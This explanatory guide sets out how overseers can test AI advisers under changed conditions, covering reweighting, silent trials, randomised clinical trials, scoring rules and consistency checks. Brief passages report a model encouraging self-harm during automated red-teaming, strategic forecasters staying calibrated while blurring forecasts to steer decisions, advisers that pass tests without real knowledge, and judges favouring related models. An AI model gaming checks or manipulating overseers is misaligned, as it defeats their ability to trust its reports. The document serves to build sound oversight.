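Each method works well for the cause it assumes but does worse than no adjustment for the other cause. To handle both, Leest and colleagues use the data system's logs, which record details such as whether two tables joined correctly or when a figure was last updated. They reproduce the recorded fault in the old labelled data, then reweight using only variables that the fault did not affect. In tests on twelve public datasets with simulated missing data, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.70 points on average, compared with 2.55 for plain reweighting and 3.38 for assuming no change.

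In these tests the researchers knew which faults they had introduced, and real faults are harder to identify. The method also missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week of a twelve-week demonstration, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. The cause was never identified, but it was not one of the simulated faults. Outcomes arrived 37 days late in this case, so an operator would have relied on the wrong estimate for over a month.

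### Put a limit on the effect of omitted context

Rather than assume that nothing important is missing, an overseer can ask how wrong the estimate would be if something were. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on altered versions of competition mathematics problems that it had probably seen in training. A standard adjustment for the observed shift gave estimates that were too optimistic, especially when the alteration changed the logic of a problem and not just its surface. Written out in full, their limit on the error is

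$$|\text{error}| \le \rho \, C_Y \, C_D \, \sigma \, \nu$$

The analyst can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the records. $\sigma$ measures how much the adviser's mistakes vary in ways the recorded variables don't explain, and $\nu$ grows as the weights become more unequal. The analyst has to assume values for the omitted variables' effect on the mistakes ($C_Y$), their effect on the difference between the settings ($C_D$), and how strongly these two effects are correlated ($\rho$, from 0 to 1).

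Suppose that, after rare snowy winters, meltwater affected one in twenty of the warm dry weeks in the old basins, and that it affects all of them in the manager's basin. The old records give $\sigma$ = 0.37 and $\nu$ = 1.20. The true values of the other three factors are $C_Y$ = 0.24, $C_D$ = 4.0 and $\rho$ = 1. The product of all five is 0.42, which equals the gap between the estimated 86% and the true 44%. But the manager doesn't know those three true values. If she guessed 1 for $C_D$, she would put the worst case at about 75%.

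To choose plausible values, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a variable that the analyst does have and measuring how much it would have mattered. The manager could hide temperature, but it has almost no effect on inflow in basins without snow, so this test would make omissions look harmless. The limit also requires that every combination of facts in the new setting, including the omitted ones, sometimes occurred in the old one. If no old basin had snow, $C_D$ has no finite value and the formula gives no limit.

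### What a large or small difference means

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared measured differences between sets of requests with the actual harm to performance. They trained small language models on real requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. A second model, trained on the kind of requests used in the test, answered the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The similarity score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and random samples drawn from the same set of requests score 0.96.

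| What differed | Similarity of requests | Comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Requests were most alike across user groups and had almost nothing in common across places, yet the models lost about as often in both comparisons. The test's design may partly explain the contrast with periods, because the two models in that test could have trained on data from some of the same months. Across periods, larger differences did go with larger losses.

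From a large difference, the overseer can therefore conclude that the old tests cover few cases like hers, but not that the adviser is wrong. A basin where it rained every week would be exactly as easy to tell from the old ones as the manager's, with the best classifier again right 65% of the time, but the adviser would be right in 80% of that basin's weeks.

A small difference shows only that the recorded inputs are alike. If 70% of weeks in the manager's basin were rainy, as in the old basins, a classifier could do no better than chance at telling them apart, and reweighting would leave the estimated accuracy at 83%, but the true accuracy would be 62%. The result also depends on which model is used for the comparison. With most of the simpler language models they used, Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between the original mathematics problems and those with altered logic.

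The manager should therefore ask people who know the river what affects it, and add those factors to the comparison. Once she includes snow depth, a classifier can pick out her warm dry weeks without error. No old week resembles them, so she can't reweight the old weeks to match and no longer gets the misleading 86%. She also knows which weeks to check first against actual inflows.

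## Test the advice on local cases whose outcomes are known

The reservoir manager has narrowed her doubts to warm, dry weeks, and now she needs to compare the adviser's forecasts with the actual inflow in some of those weeks. Her archive is the quickest place to find them. If it holds too few, she can have the adviser forecast new ones without acting on its forecasts, or simulate them on a computer. A randomised trial takes the most resources, but it most directly tests whether following the advice leads to better results.

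### Start with past cases

The manager's gauges have recorded the inflow for years. In an afternoon, she can give the adviser the weather from a past week, ask it to forecast the inflow, and compare the forecast with the gauge readings.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of about 27,700 of their own patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the alarm, and the software company Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. In Michigan the AUROC was 0.63, and the alarm missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

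Old cases can also make an adviser look better than it is. If the river's inflows are public, they may have been in a language model's training data, and the model may repeat the fact that the reservoir filled in April 2019 instead of predicting it. The manager should prefer weeks that are more recent than the training data or whose records were never published, and remove names and dates from the rest.

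Records can also leak the outcome. A weekly log completed on Sunday may mention that staff opened the spillway on Thursday. A patient's file may list antibiotics that a doctor ordered because she already suspected sepsis. The adviser should receive only what people knew when they had to decide, so somebody has to remove everything added to the records later.

Even a clean record contains only what its writer noticed. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied the effect of this limit at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have less training than doctors, saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one. Academic physicians rated some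 of the plans from the written notes alone.

The academics preferred the plans written with AI help. The on-site physicians, who rated 491 visits blind, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected.

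If a health worker never asked about a symptom, neither a reviewer who had only the notes nor the language model could know about it. Missing symptoms explain only part of the result, however. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. An overseer who marks advice against old notes should therefore check at least some cases against evidence from outside the notes, such as a laboratory test or a gauge reading.

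### Count the cases of each kind

Suppose an adviser makes no errors in $n$ cases. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest error rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
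| 300 | 1% |

These limits apply only to cases like those sampled. Testing the reservoir adviser on three hundred rainy weeks instead of thirty would still not reveal its fault, because its forecasts for rainy weeks are sound.

The manager needs only ten warm, dry weeks from the archive to detect a fault this large. The adviser fails if it gets five or fewer of them right, a cut-off the manager sets in advance. If it were still right in 90% of dry weeks, as in the old basins, it would fail only about 0.2% of the time. It is actually right in 20% of warm, dry weeks here, so it will fail over 99% of the time. Smaller faults need more cases, because an adviser that was right 70% of the time would fail this test only about 15% of the time.

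The ten weeks should come from different years. Weeks in the same spring share the same snow, so they tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, then $m$ weeks from one spring are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten weeks and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about 2.7.

The arithmetic also holds only if someone has marked the cases correctly. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model comments on clinicians' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's own quality team rated 100 randomly chosen cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99, which would put the rate of unsafe advice below about 3%.

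But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases is about 1 in 3,000, so luck probably doesn't explain the audit team's result. Either the cases had changed or the two groups had different standards of harm. The panel also judged that the guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, so an overseer who checked only whether the advice followed guidelines would have missed most of the harmful advice.

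### Run the adviser silently beside existing practice

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the adviser receives real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing a system in its intended setting without affecting care or operations. The manager would keep setting releases as she always has, and the adviser's forecasts would go into a file.

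This removes two problems with past cases, because next week's inflow can't be in the adviser's training data or in the records yet. A hospital can also start a silent trial with little risk to patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which radiologists never saw the AI's findings and researchers reviewed them afterwards. Hospital managers could approve the study as an evaluation of an existing service because it left the workflow unchanged.

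The main difficulties are connecting the system to live records and waiting for outcomes. The manager should set the trial's length by the number of warm, dry weeks it includes, not by the calendar. She will also have to write her own protocol. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in widely differing ways, without clear guidelines.

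Silent trials also cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the advice. This hardly matters for the inflow, which doesn't depend on what the manager releases. But if an AI recommends surgery and the doctor prescribes tablets, the outcome shows only how the patient did on tablets. *AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past data to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. For example, an analyst can look at how similar patients did after surgery, but this will mislead her if doctors chose surgery for reasons missing from the records.

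Some faults appear only when people use the system. Penda's clinicians reported that AI Consult asked for details of patients' histories that the clinics did not routinely collect, and for tests they could not perform. Observers who sat with the clinicians found that replies often came too late to be useful, because the tool slowed sharply as more clinicians used it at once. Tests before deployment had not shown this slowdown. Penda rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average.

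Penda also used shadow mode after launch. Korom and colleagues ran the tool silently for clinicians who did not have access to it, and compared how often the two groups left serious alerts unresolved at the end of a visit. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did so only slightly less often, so Penda learned early that many clinicians were not acting on the advice.

### Stop as soon as the evidence is clear

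The manager will want to look at the results as new cases come in. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if she runs it once, at a sample size she chose beforehand. If she repeats it every week and stops at the first bad result, the chance of rejecting a sound adviser keeps growing.

*Testing by betting* allows a verdict at any time. Suppose the developer claims that the adviser is right in 90% of dry weeks in this basin too. The manager starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets it against the claim in every warm dry week. When the adviser is wrong, her stake grows fivefold. When it is right, she keeps five ninths of it. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because her stake stays the same on average:

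$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{9} = 1$$

If the claim is true, the game is fair, and the chance of the player's stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays (Ville's inequality). She can therefore check the stake every week and reject the claim once the stake reaches 20.

Suppose the adviser is wrong in the first warm dry week, right in the second and wrong in the next two. Her stake goes from 1 to 5, 2.8, 13.9 and then 69, which is above 20, so she can stop after four weeks. She did not need to guess that the adviser's true accuracy was 20%. Any other fair payoff would have been valid if she fixed it before seeing the week's inflow, though the test might have taken longer. If the stake never reaches 20, she has failed to refute the claim, which is weaker than confirming it.

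### Combine a few human labels with many machine labels

A gauge provides an outcome label every week with almost no human effort. In a clinic, a physician may have to read each case to decide whether the advice was sound, so overseers often use another language model to grade the advice.

Suppose a machine judge rates 78% of 1,000 recommendations as sound. A physician checks 50 of them at random. The judge rated 40 of these as sound, but she accepts only 36 of the 40 and rejects the other 10. The judge therefore overcounted sound recommendations by 4 in 50, or 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 70%. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with about 12 from her 50 ratings alone. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, helps most when machine labels are plentiful and fairly accurate.

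Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, combine the two kinds of label in a betting test that can gain from them even when the machine's are poor. Their main example asks whether a new model is more accurate than an old one that has been in use for some time. Each round of the test has four steps:

1. Collect a small batch of the new model's answers with human labels, and a larger batch with machine labels only.
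2. Use the human labels to train a small predictor, which guesses how a human would have marked the rest.
3. Do the same with many batches from the old model's records.
4. Give each batch a score that rises with the number of predicted correct answers. Multiply the stake by the new batch's score divided by the average score of all the batches, including the new one.

If the new model is no better than the old one, its batch is interchangeable with the others and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair even if the predictor is bad. However, the test may take longer to detect a real difference with a bad predictor. An overseer who suspects that an adviser has become *worse* in her setting can count errors instead of correct answers.

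In one experiment, Tenzer and colleagues compared two small language models of similar accuracy on mathematics problems. Each round had 10 answers with true labels and either 10 or 60 with labels from a larger model. Adding the new bet to existing tests made them more likely to detect the difference between the models at both label counts, although every test was weak with only 10 machine labels per round. The method needs enough of the old model's records to establish how it normally performs. False alarms become more common if those records are unrepresentative.

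It also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers, and a change of setting can easily break this assumption. A judge that shared the rain-only framework would approve of "no rise" in warm dry weeks, so it would overlook errors in the snow-fed basin that had hardly occurred in the old basins. The Penda data may show a similar problem. When physicians marked the visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When GPT-4.1 marked them, the reduction was 22%. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which is from the same company as GPT-4.1, and a judge may rate notes more highly when a related model helped to write them.

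### Simulate users and settings

A simulator can produce cases that the archive lacks. With a computer model of her river, the manager could simulate a thousand warm, dry weeks in an hour, with any depth of snow. She could also have a language model play an upstream dam operator who asks the adviser for help, to see which questions the adviser gets wrong.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Transluce trains AI agents to search for situations in which a model behaves in a specified bad way. In one example, an agent wrote a message as a simulated depressed user, and the model encouraged self-harm in reply. Such replies are rare, so a small sample of ordinary conversations would probably have missed them. But the search doesn't show how often such situations arise in real use, so Transluce is also building simulated users that behave more like real ones.

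A simulator contains only what its builders put into it. If the manager's river model has no snow component, the adviser can pass every test without accounting for snow. Similarly, a simulated dam operator will mention only the concerns that the language model associates with dam operators, so people who know the place should read the transcripts before anyone relies on them.

Local people can also write the cases. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from local health workers. Part of their motivation was earlier evidence that language models perform differently on African medical questions than on American exam questions, probably in part because diseases, symptoms and equipment differ.

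Written cases have their own weakness, which is that the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, language models answered case descriptions written in Kenya more accurately and safely than clinicians did. In a real consultation, someone first has to notice the facts and record them, and at the clinics in Kano much could go wrong before the language model received anything.

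### Run a randomised trial

A randomised trial compares similar cases with and without the advice, so it measures the overall effect of using the system, including how people respond to it. AI Consult has been tested in two such trials. In the study by Korom and colleagues, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The researchers collected data on 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

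By this measure the system transferred well to a setting quite unlike its developer's. Penda had adapted a general-purpose model by adding Kenyan guidelines and details of its own clinics to the instructions, and had repeatedly adjusted the alerts with its clinicians. But the evidence came from written notes, and the Kano study shows that notes can improve without any improvement in care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

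The second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff who did not know which clinicians had the tool telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. A treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a diagnosis the clinician had missed.

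| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The odds ratios are adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The notes clearly improved again. The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit for patients. The true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool did not appear to cause any serious adverse events, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

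Even 9,691 patients were too few because failures were rare. The researchers had planned for about 9,000, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall half that size, from 2% to 1.5%, would have taken over 40,000. For hospital admissions and deaths, the estimate was over 100,000.

Most overseers will have no trial to consult. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

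The reservoir manager can use ten weeks from her archive to find a fault in the advice in an afternoon, without risking a flood in the town. She could instead toss a coin each week to decide whether to follow the advice, but that would risk a flood, and a spring with ten warm dry weeks would give her only about five weeks when she followed it and five when she didn't. These would not be separate trials, because water she keeps in one week is still there the next.

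## Ask for forecasts that would expose a wrong model, and score them

When the manager tested the adviser on her archive, she marked each forecast right or wrong, so a 51% chance of a rise counted the same as a 99% chance. To use the information lost this way, she writes down each forecast before she knows the outcome, scores it with a rule that rewards accurate probabilities, and concentrates on weeks when a right and a wrong framework would give different forecasts.

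### Score a probability

The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser gives a 10% chance that the inflow will rise in a warm dry week, and it does. The adviser's score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while a forecast of 80% would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the inflow hadn't risen, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.64, so a single week can favour the worse forecaster.

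Over many weeks, a forecaster does best by stating the true chance. If that chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. In warm dry weeks, where $p$ is 0.8, a forecaster who states 80% scores 0.16 on average, and one who states 10% scores 0.65.

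A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. Some natural-looking rules lack it. If the manager scored forecasts by the difference without squaring it, a forecaster who believed there was an 80% chance would receive an average penalty of 0.32 for saying so and 0.20 for claiming to be certain.

### A calibrated forecaster can be useless

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose that of fifty weeks at the reservoir, 25 are cold and dry, 15 are rainy, and 10 are warm and dry, and that the inflow rises in 45% of the fifty on average. A forecaster who says 45% every week is perfectly calibrated, but the manager can't tell from these forecasts when to make room for more water.

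The table compares four ways of forecasting those fifty weeks.

| Forecasts | Calibrated | Average Brier score | In warm dry weeks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% every week | Yes | 0.248 | 0.283 |
| 80% if rainy, 10% if dry (the adviser) | No | 0.223 | 0.650 |
| 80% if rainy, 30% if dry | Yes | 0.195 | 0.410 |
| 80% if rainy or warm, 10% if cold and dry | Yes | 0.125 | 0.160 |

The adviser's average score is better than the useless forecaster's because the adviser is right about the other forty weeks. The manager would see the fault only by scoring warm dry weeks separately or by checking calibration, which would show that the inflow rises 30% of the time when the adviser gives a 10% chance.

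Checking calibration does not expose the flaw in the third row's forecaster. A developer could produce this forecaster in good faith by retraining the adviser on local outcomes while still giving it only rainfall data. The adviser would correctly learn that the inflow rises in 30% of dry weeks. But the manager makes room in the reservoir only when the chance of a rise is above 30%, so she would still keep it full through every week of melt.

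An adviser trying to keep the reservoir full could give the same forecasts on purpose. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities but gains from particular decisions. They show that such an expert can stay calibrated while merging high and low forecasts into vaguer ones. Their example compares three forecasters over ten days, when the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A forecaster who truthfully states 80% or 20% passes the calibration test, as does a vague one who states 60% or 40%, but one who states 100% or 0% fails. The vague forecaster still has the worst Brier score, at 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the truthful one and 0.20 for the one who fails.

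### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists and statisticians have asked whether any test can separate an expert from someone who knows nothing. In the standard setting, the tester assumes nothing about the process that produces the outcomes. The test must be fair, meaning that an expert who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass the calibration test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) explain in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that a forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can make them calibrated in the long run for every possible sequence of outcomes. He needs the randomness because, if he followed a fixed rule, it might rain on exactly the days when he put the chance of rain below 50%, and his forecasts would be badly wrong.

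In 2003, Sandroni extended this to every fair test that ends after a fixed number of periods and uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. Sandroni treated the test as a game in which nature picks the process and the forecaster picks a theory. A forecaster who knew how nature chose could announce the correct probabilities and pass, because the test is fair. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who may randomise can guarantee the same result without knowing how nature chose. Some random mixture of theories therefore passes whatever the process is, though the proof doesn't show how to find that mixture.

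Later work relaxed the assumptions. Shmaya showed in 2008 that endless data alone does not help the tester. Knowing that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias, does not help her either if her data is finite. But Sandroni and Shmaya's *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) gives a tester who has both that knowledge and endless data a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing.

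All these results concern a forecaster who chooses forecasts in order to pass the test. The reservoir adviser instead applies the same rule to every dry week, and an ordinary calibration check exposes it within a year. The results become relevant if a developer trains an adviser on the overseer's own test, because training might then teach it to pass without any knowledge of snow, even if nobody intended to cheat. The manager can reduce this risk by not showing the developer her scored questions or how she groups them.

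### Ask for the whole theory, or for a bet

One way around Sandroni's result is to demand more than a forecast for each period. Olszewski and Sandroni's test requires a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. A correct theory passes with probability one, and any random strategy for faking one is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes. These sequences are a topologically large set, but they may be very unlikely. For any finite list of processes that might generate the outcomes, an ignorant forecaster can still find a strategy that almost certainly passes under all of them.

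The idea is easier to use with an AI adviser than with a person, because an overseer can run the adviser on as many imaginary weeks as she likes. The short program that compared forecasts at −5°C and 15°C did this on a small scale, and an overseer could use it in October to find out what the adviser would forecast in April.

Overseers can also offer a contract that only a knowledgeable forecaster would accept. If experts are defined by what they already know, no contract can screen out everyone else and still be acceptable to every expert. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who can find out what he needs to know. In their contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he considers least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

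For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes and two models, each giving a different outcome a 75% chance. The payment is $36 and the penalty is $80. Someone with no idea which model is right has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose $4 and refuses. An expert who starts out equally unsure can run a pilot study that points to the right model three times in four. This cuts her chance of paying the penalty to 37.5%, so she expects to gain $6 before the cost of the study, and she accepts if the study costs less than that.

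The contract assumes that people care about expected money and that only experts can run the study. An ignorant forecaster who feels sure of one outcome will still accept it, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can prevent this. The reservoir adviser's developer would be such a forecaster. In a warm dry week, he would name "rise" as the unlikely outcome and expect to gain $28. He would instead lose $28 on average, and the bet would not reveal his mistake beforehand.

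*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a contract that pays each of two experts the difference between their Brier scores plus a small bonus. An ignorant expert refuses the contract if he judges it by its worst case and thinks his rival may know the truth. The contract can screen out such experts even with a single outcome, but an expert who sincerely believes a wrong model would still accept it.

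### Compare two forecasters

Often the overseer only needs to know which of two forecasters to follow. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) compares them by their likelihood ratio. The tester multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened, then divides one forecaster's product by the other's.

They prove that this is essentially the only comparison that meets three conditions. First, it must depend on the forecasts and not on who made them. Second, neither forecaster should expect, by his own probabilities, that it will strongly favour his rival. Third, it must be able to favour a forecaster when something happens that he considered sufficiently more likely than his rival did.

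The forecaster with the better score can still be wrong. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether it rains, and one forecaster always states 60% while the other always states 10%. After ten days with five rainy ones, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 135 to 1, even though the true probability is 50%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reach a stronger conclusion by assuming that one of two forecasters knows the true process. In that case, either the likelihood ratio identifies that forecaster, or the other's forecasts are also close to the truth.

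Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test checks calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose the manager compares the adviser with a second forecaster that accounts for snow. In the warm dry weeks, and only then, the adviser forecasts 10% and the second forecaster 80%, so she can find those weeks without knowing in advance that temperature matters. The inflow rises in 80% of them, so the adviser fails and the second forecaster passes. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. When such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one can pass only under a topologically small set of processes.

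Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) point out in *On comparison of expert* that comparing two forecasters must sometimes be inconclusive, for instance when they always agree. Comparison is useful against a mistaken adviser because it works whether or not the adviser is trying to deceive anyone. But it requires a second forecaster that makes different mistakes.

### Find the weeks on which two frameworks disagree

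The second forecaster can be a *rival framework*, a different account of the same setting kept for comparison. After talking to the farmer by the river, the manager might write one down in which a warm, dry week is as likely to bring a rise as a rainy one. She then looks for *discriminating predictions*, on which the two frameworks differ.

| What happens | Chance under the adviser's framework | Chance under the snow-fed framework | Likelihood ratio |
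|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in a warm dry week | 10% | 80% | 8 to 1 for snow |
| No rise in a warm dry week | 90% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 against snow |
| Rise in a rainy week | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| No rise in a rainy week | 20% | 20% | 1 to 1 |

If the inflow rises in four of five warm dry weeks, the ratios multiply to

$$\frac{8^4}{4.5} \approx 910$$

The outcomes are about 910 times more probable under the snow-fed framework. Forty rainy weeks would give a ratio of 1 to 1, however accurate the forecasts, because both frameworks predict the same thing.

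The ratio measures how far the manager should change her mind, so she also needs a starting point. If she first put the odds at 100 to 1 against the snow-fed framework, multiplying by the ratios from five such weeks would bring them to about 9 to 1 in its favour. This assumes each week is independent evidence, so she should give less weight to weeks that depend on the same spring's snow.

The 910 to 1 ratio compares only these two frameworks. In a third possible framework, farmers upstream open the sluices of their ponds in warm weather, which raises the inflow in 80% of warm dry weeks. This fits the five weeks exactly as well as the snow-fed framework does. To tell the snow and sluice frameworks apart, the manager needs a new prediction on which they differ, such as whether the inflow still rises in warm dry weeks after the snow has gone.

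She may not have to wait that long. Meltwater rises and falls with the heat of the day, so the snow-fed framework predicts a daily cycle in the river that weekly sluice openings would not produce. Predicting such details can give her several tests in a week.

### Check related forecasts when outcomes come too late

Some forecasts resolve too late for their scores to be useful. The manager may want to know the chance that the dam will overflow by 2036, but she can't wait ten years to score the answer. She can still check whether the adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of an overflow by 2036 cannot be lower than the chance of one by 2031. The chance of deep snow, multiplied by the chance of an overflow given deep snow, must equal the chance of both.

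*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such rules on that year's models. One rule requires the chances of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule by a clear margin, comparable to a total of 110%, on 58% of questions from forecasting websites.

Some consistency checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. On those questions, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so more consistent models tended to forecast better. Inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the same questions, but −0.36 on questions made from news articles. Part of the correlation may arise because more capable models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

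*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock would fall slightly the next day and a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, but an 81.67% chance of one or the other. Betting a third of a dollar on each of the three events, in the right direction, earns about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

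One study asked 15 models 14 related questions about each stock, one question per session. The average profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 to 19.9 cents per dollar staked. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. An overseer who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions. The study covers only stock returns. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two checks of consistency among the possible outcomes of a single event.

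Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to obey particular consistency rules, accuracy did not reliably improve. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 result for the reverse effect, in which training a model on forecasting outcomes also made it more consistent.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make forecasts consistent. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts without special training removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. A small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions improved the score by 9% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without that reasoning, accuracy improved by less than 3%.

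Forecasts can be consistent and still false, like the adviser's written account of the reservoir. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the ten checks. The reservoir adviser could give a 10% chance of a rise in a warm dry week, a 90% chance of no rise, and a 65% chance of at least one rise in ten such weeks. These numbers are consistent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65), but in the snow-fed basin at least one rise is almost certain.

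### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

Yuan and colleagues set out to improve the forecasts of GPT-5.1 with access to a news search. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, from prediction markets and public datasets. Its Brier score was 0.152, and their method lowered this to 0.138. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. They describe AI forecasters as competitive with human experts, but their experiments include no human comparison. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

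The manager can't compare these scores with the adviser's, because the term $p(1-p)$ makes some questions harder than others even for a perfect forecaster. Skill at forecasting elections or prices also doesn't show that an adviser knows about snow. The manager can compare two forecasters fairly only on the same weeks in her own basin.

### Better forecasts do not always make better advice

An adviser can extrapolate a trend correctly without knowing what causes it or what would happen if somebody intervened. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, build and fight. The researchers can look up hidden facts, such as how aggressive a civilisation is, and can reload a saved game with one change to see the effect.

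They gave eleven language models written histories of the games and tested three abilities:

1. Forecasting how each game would continue, including quantities such as wealth and events such as the capture of a city.
2. Inferring hidden facts, such as a civilisation's traits or how often disasters strike.
3. Predicting how a specific change, such as extra money in the treasury, would alter later results.

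GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities but did slightly worse than chance at inferring traits. In the main test setting, all eleven models predicted the size of a change's effects less accurately than someone who always predicted no effect would have. They overreacted and shifted their forecasts about as much after trivial changes as after real ones.

Information about the setting helped considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 on a combined scale where 100 is the estimated best possible result, and 51 when it was given some tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities.

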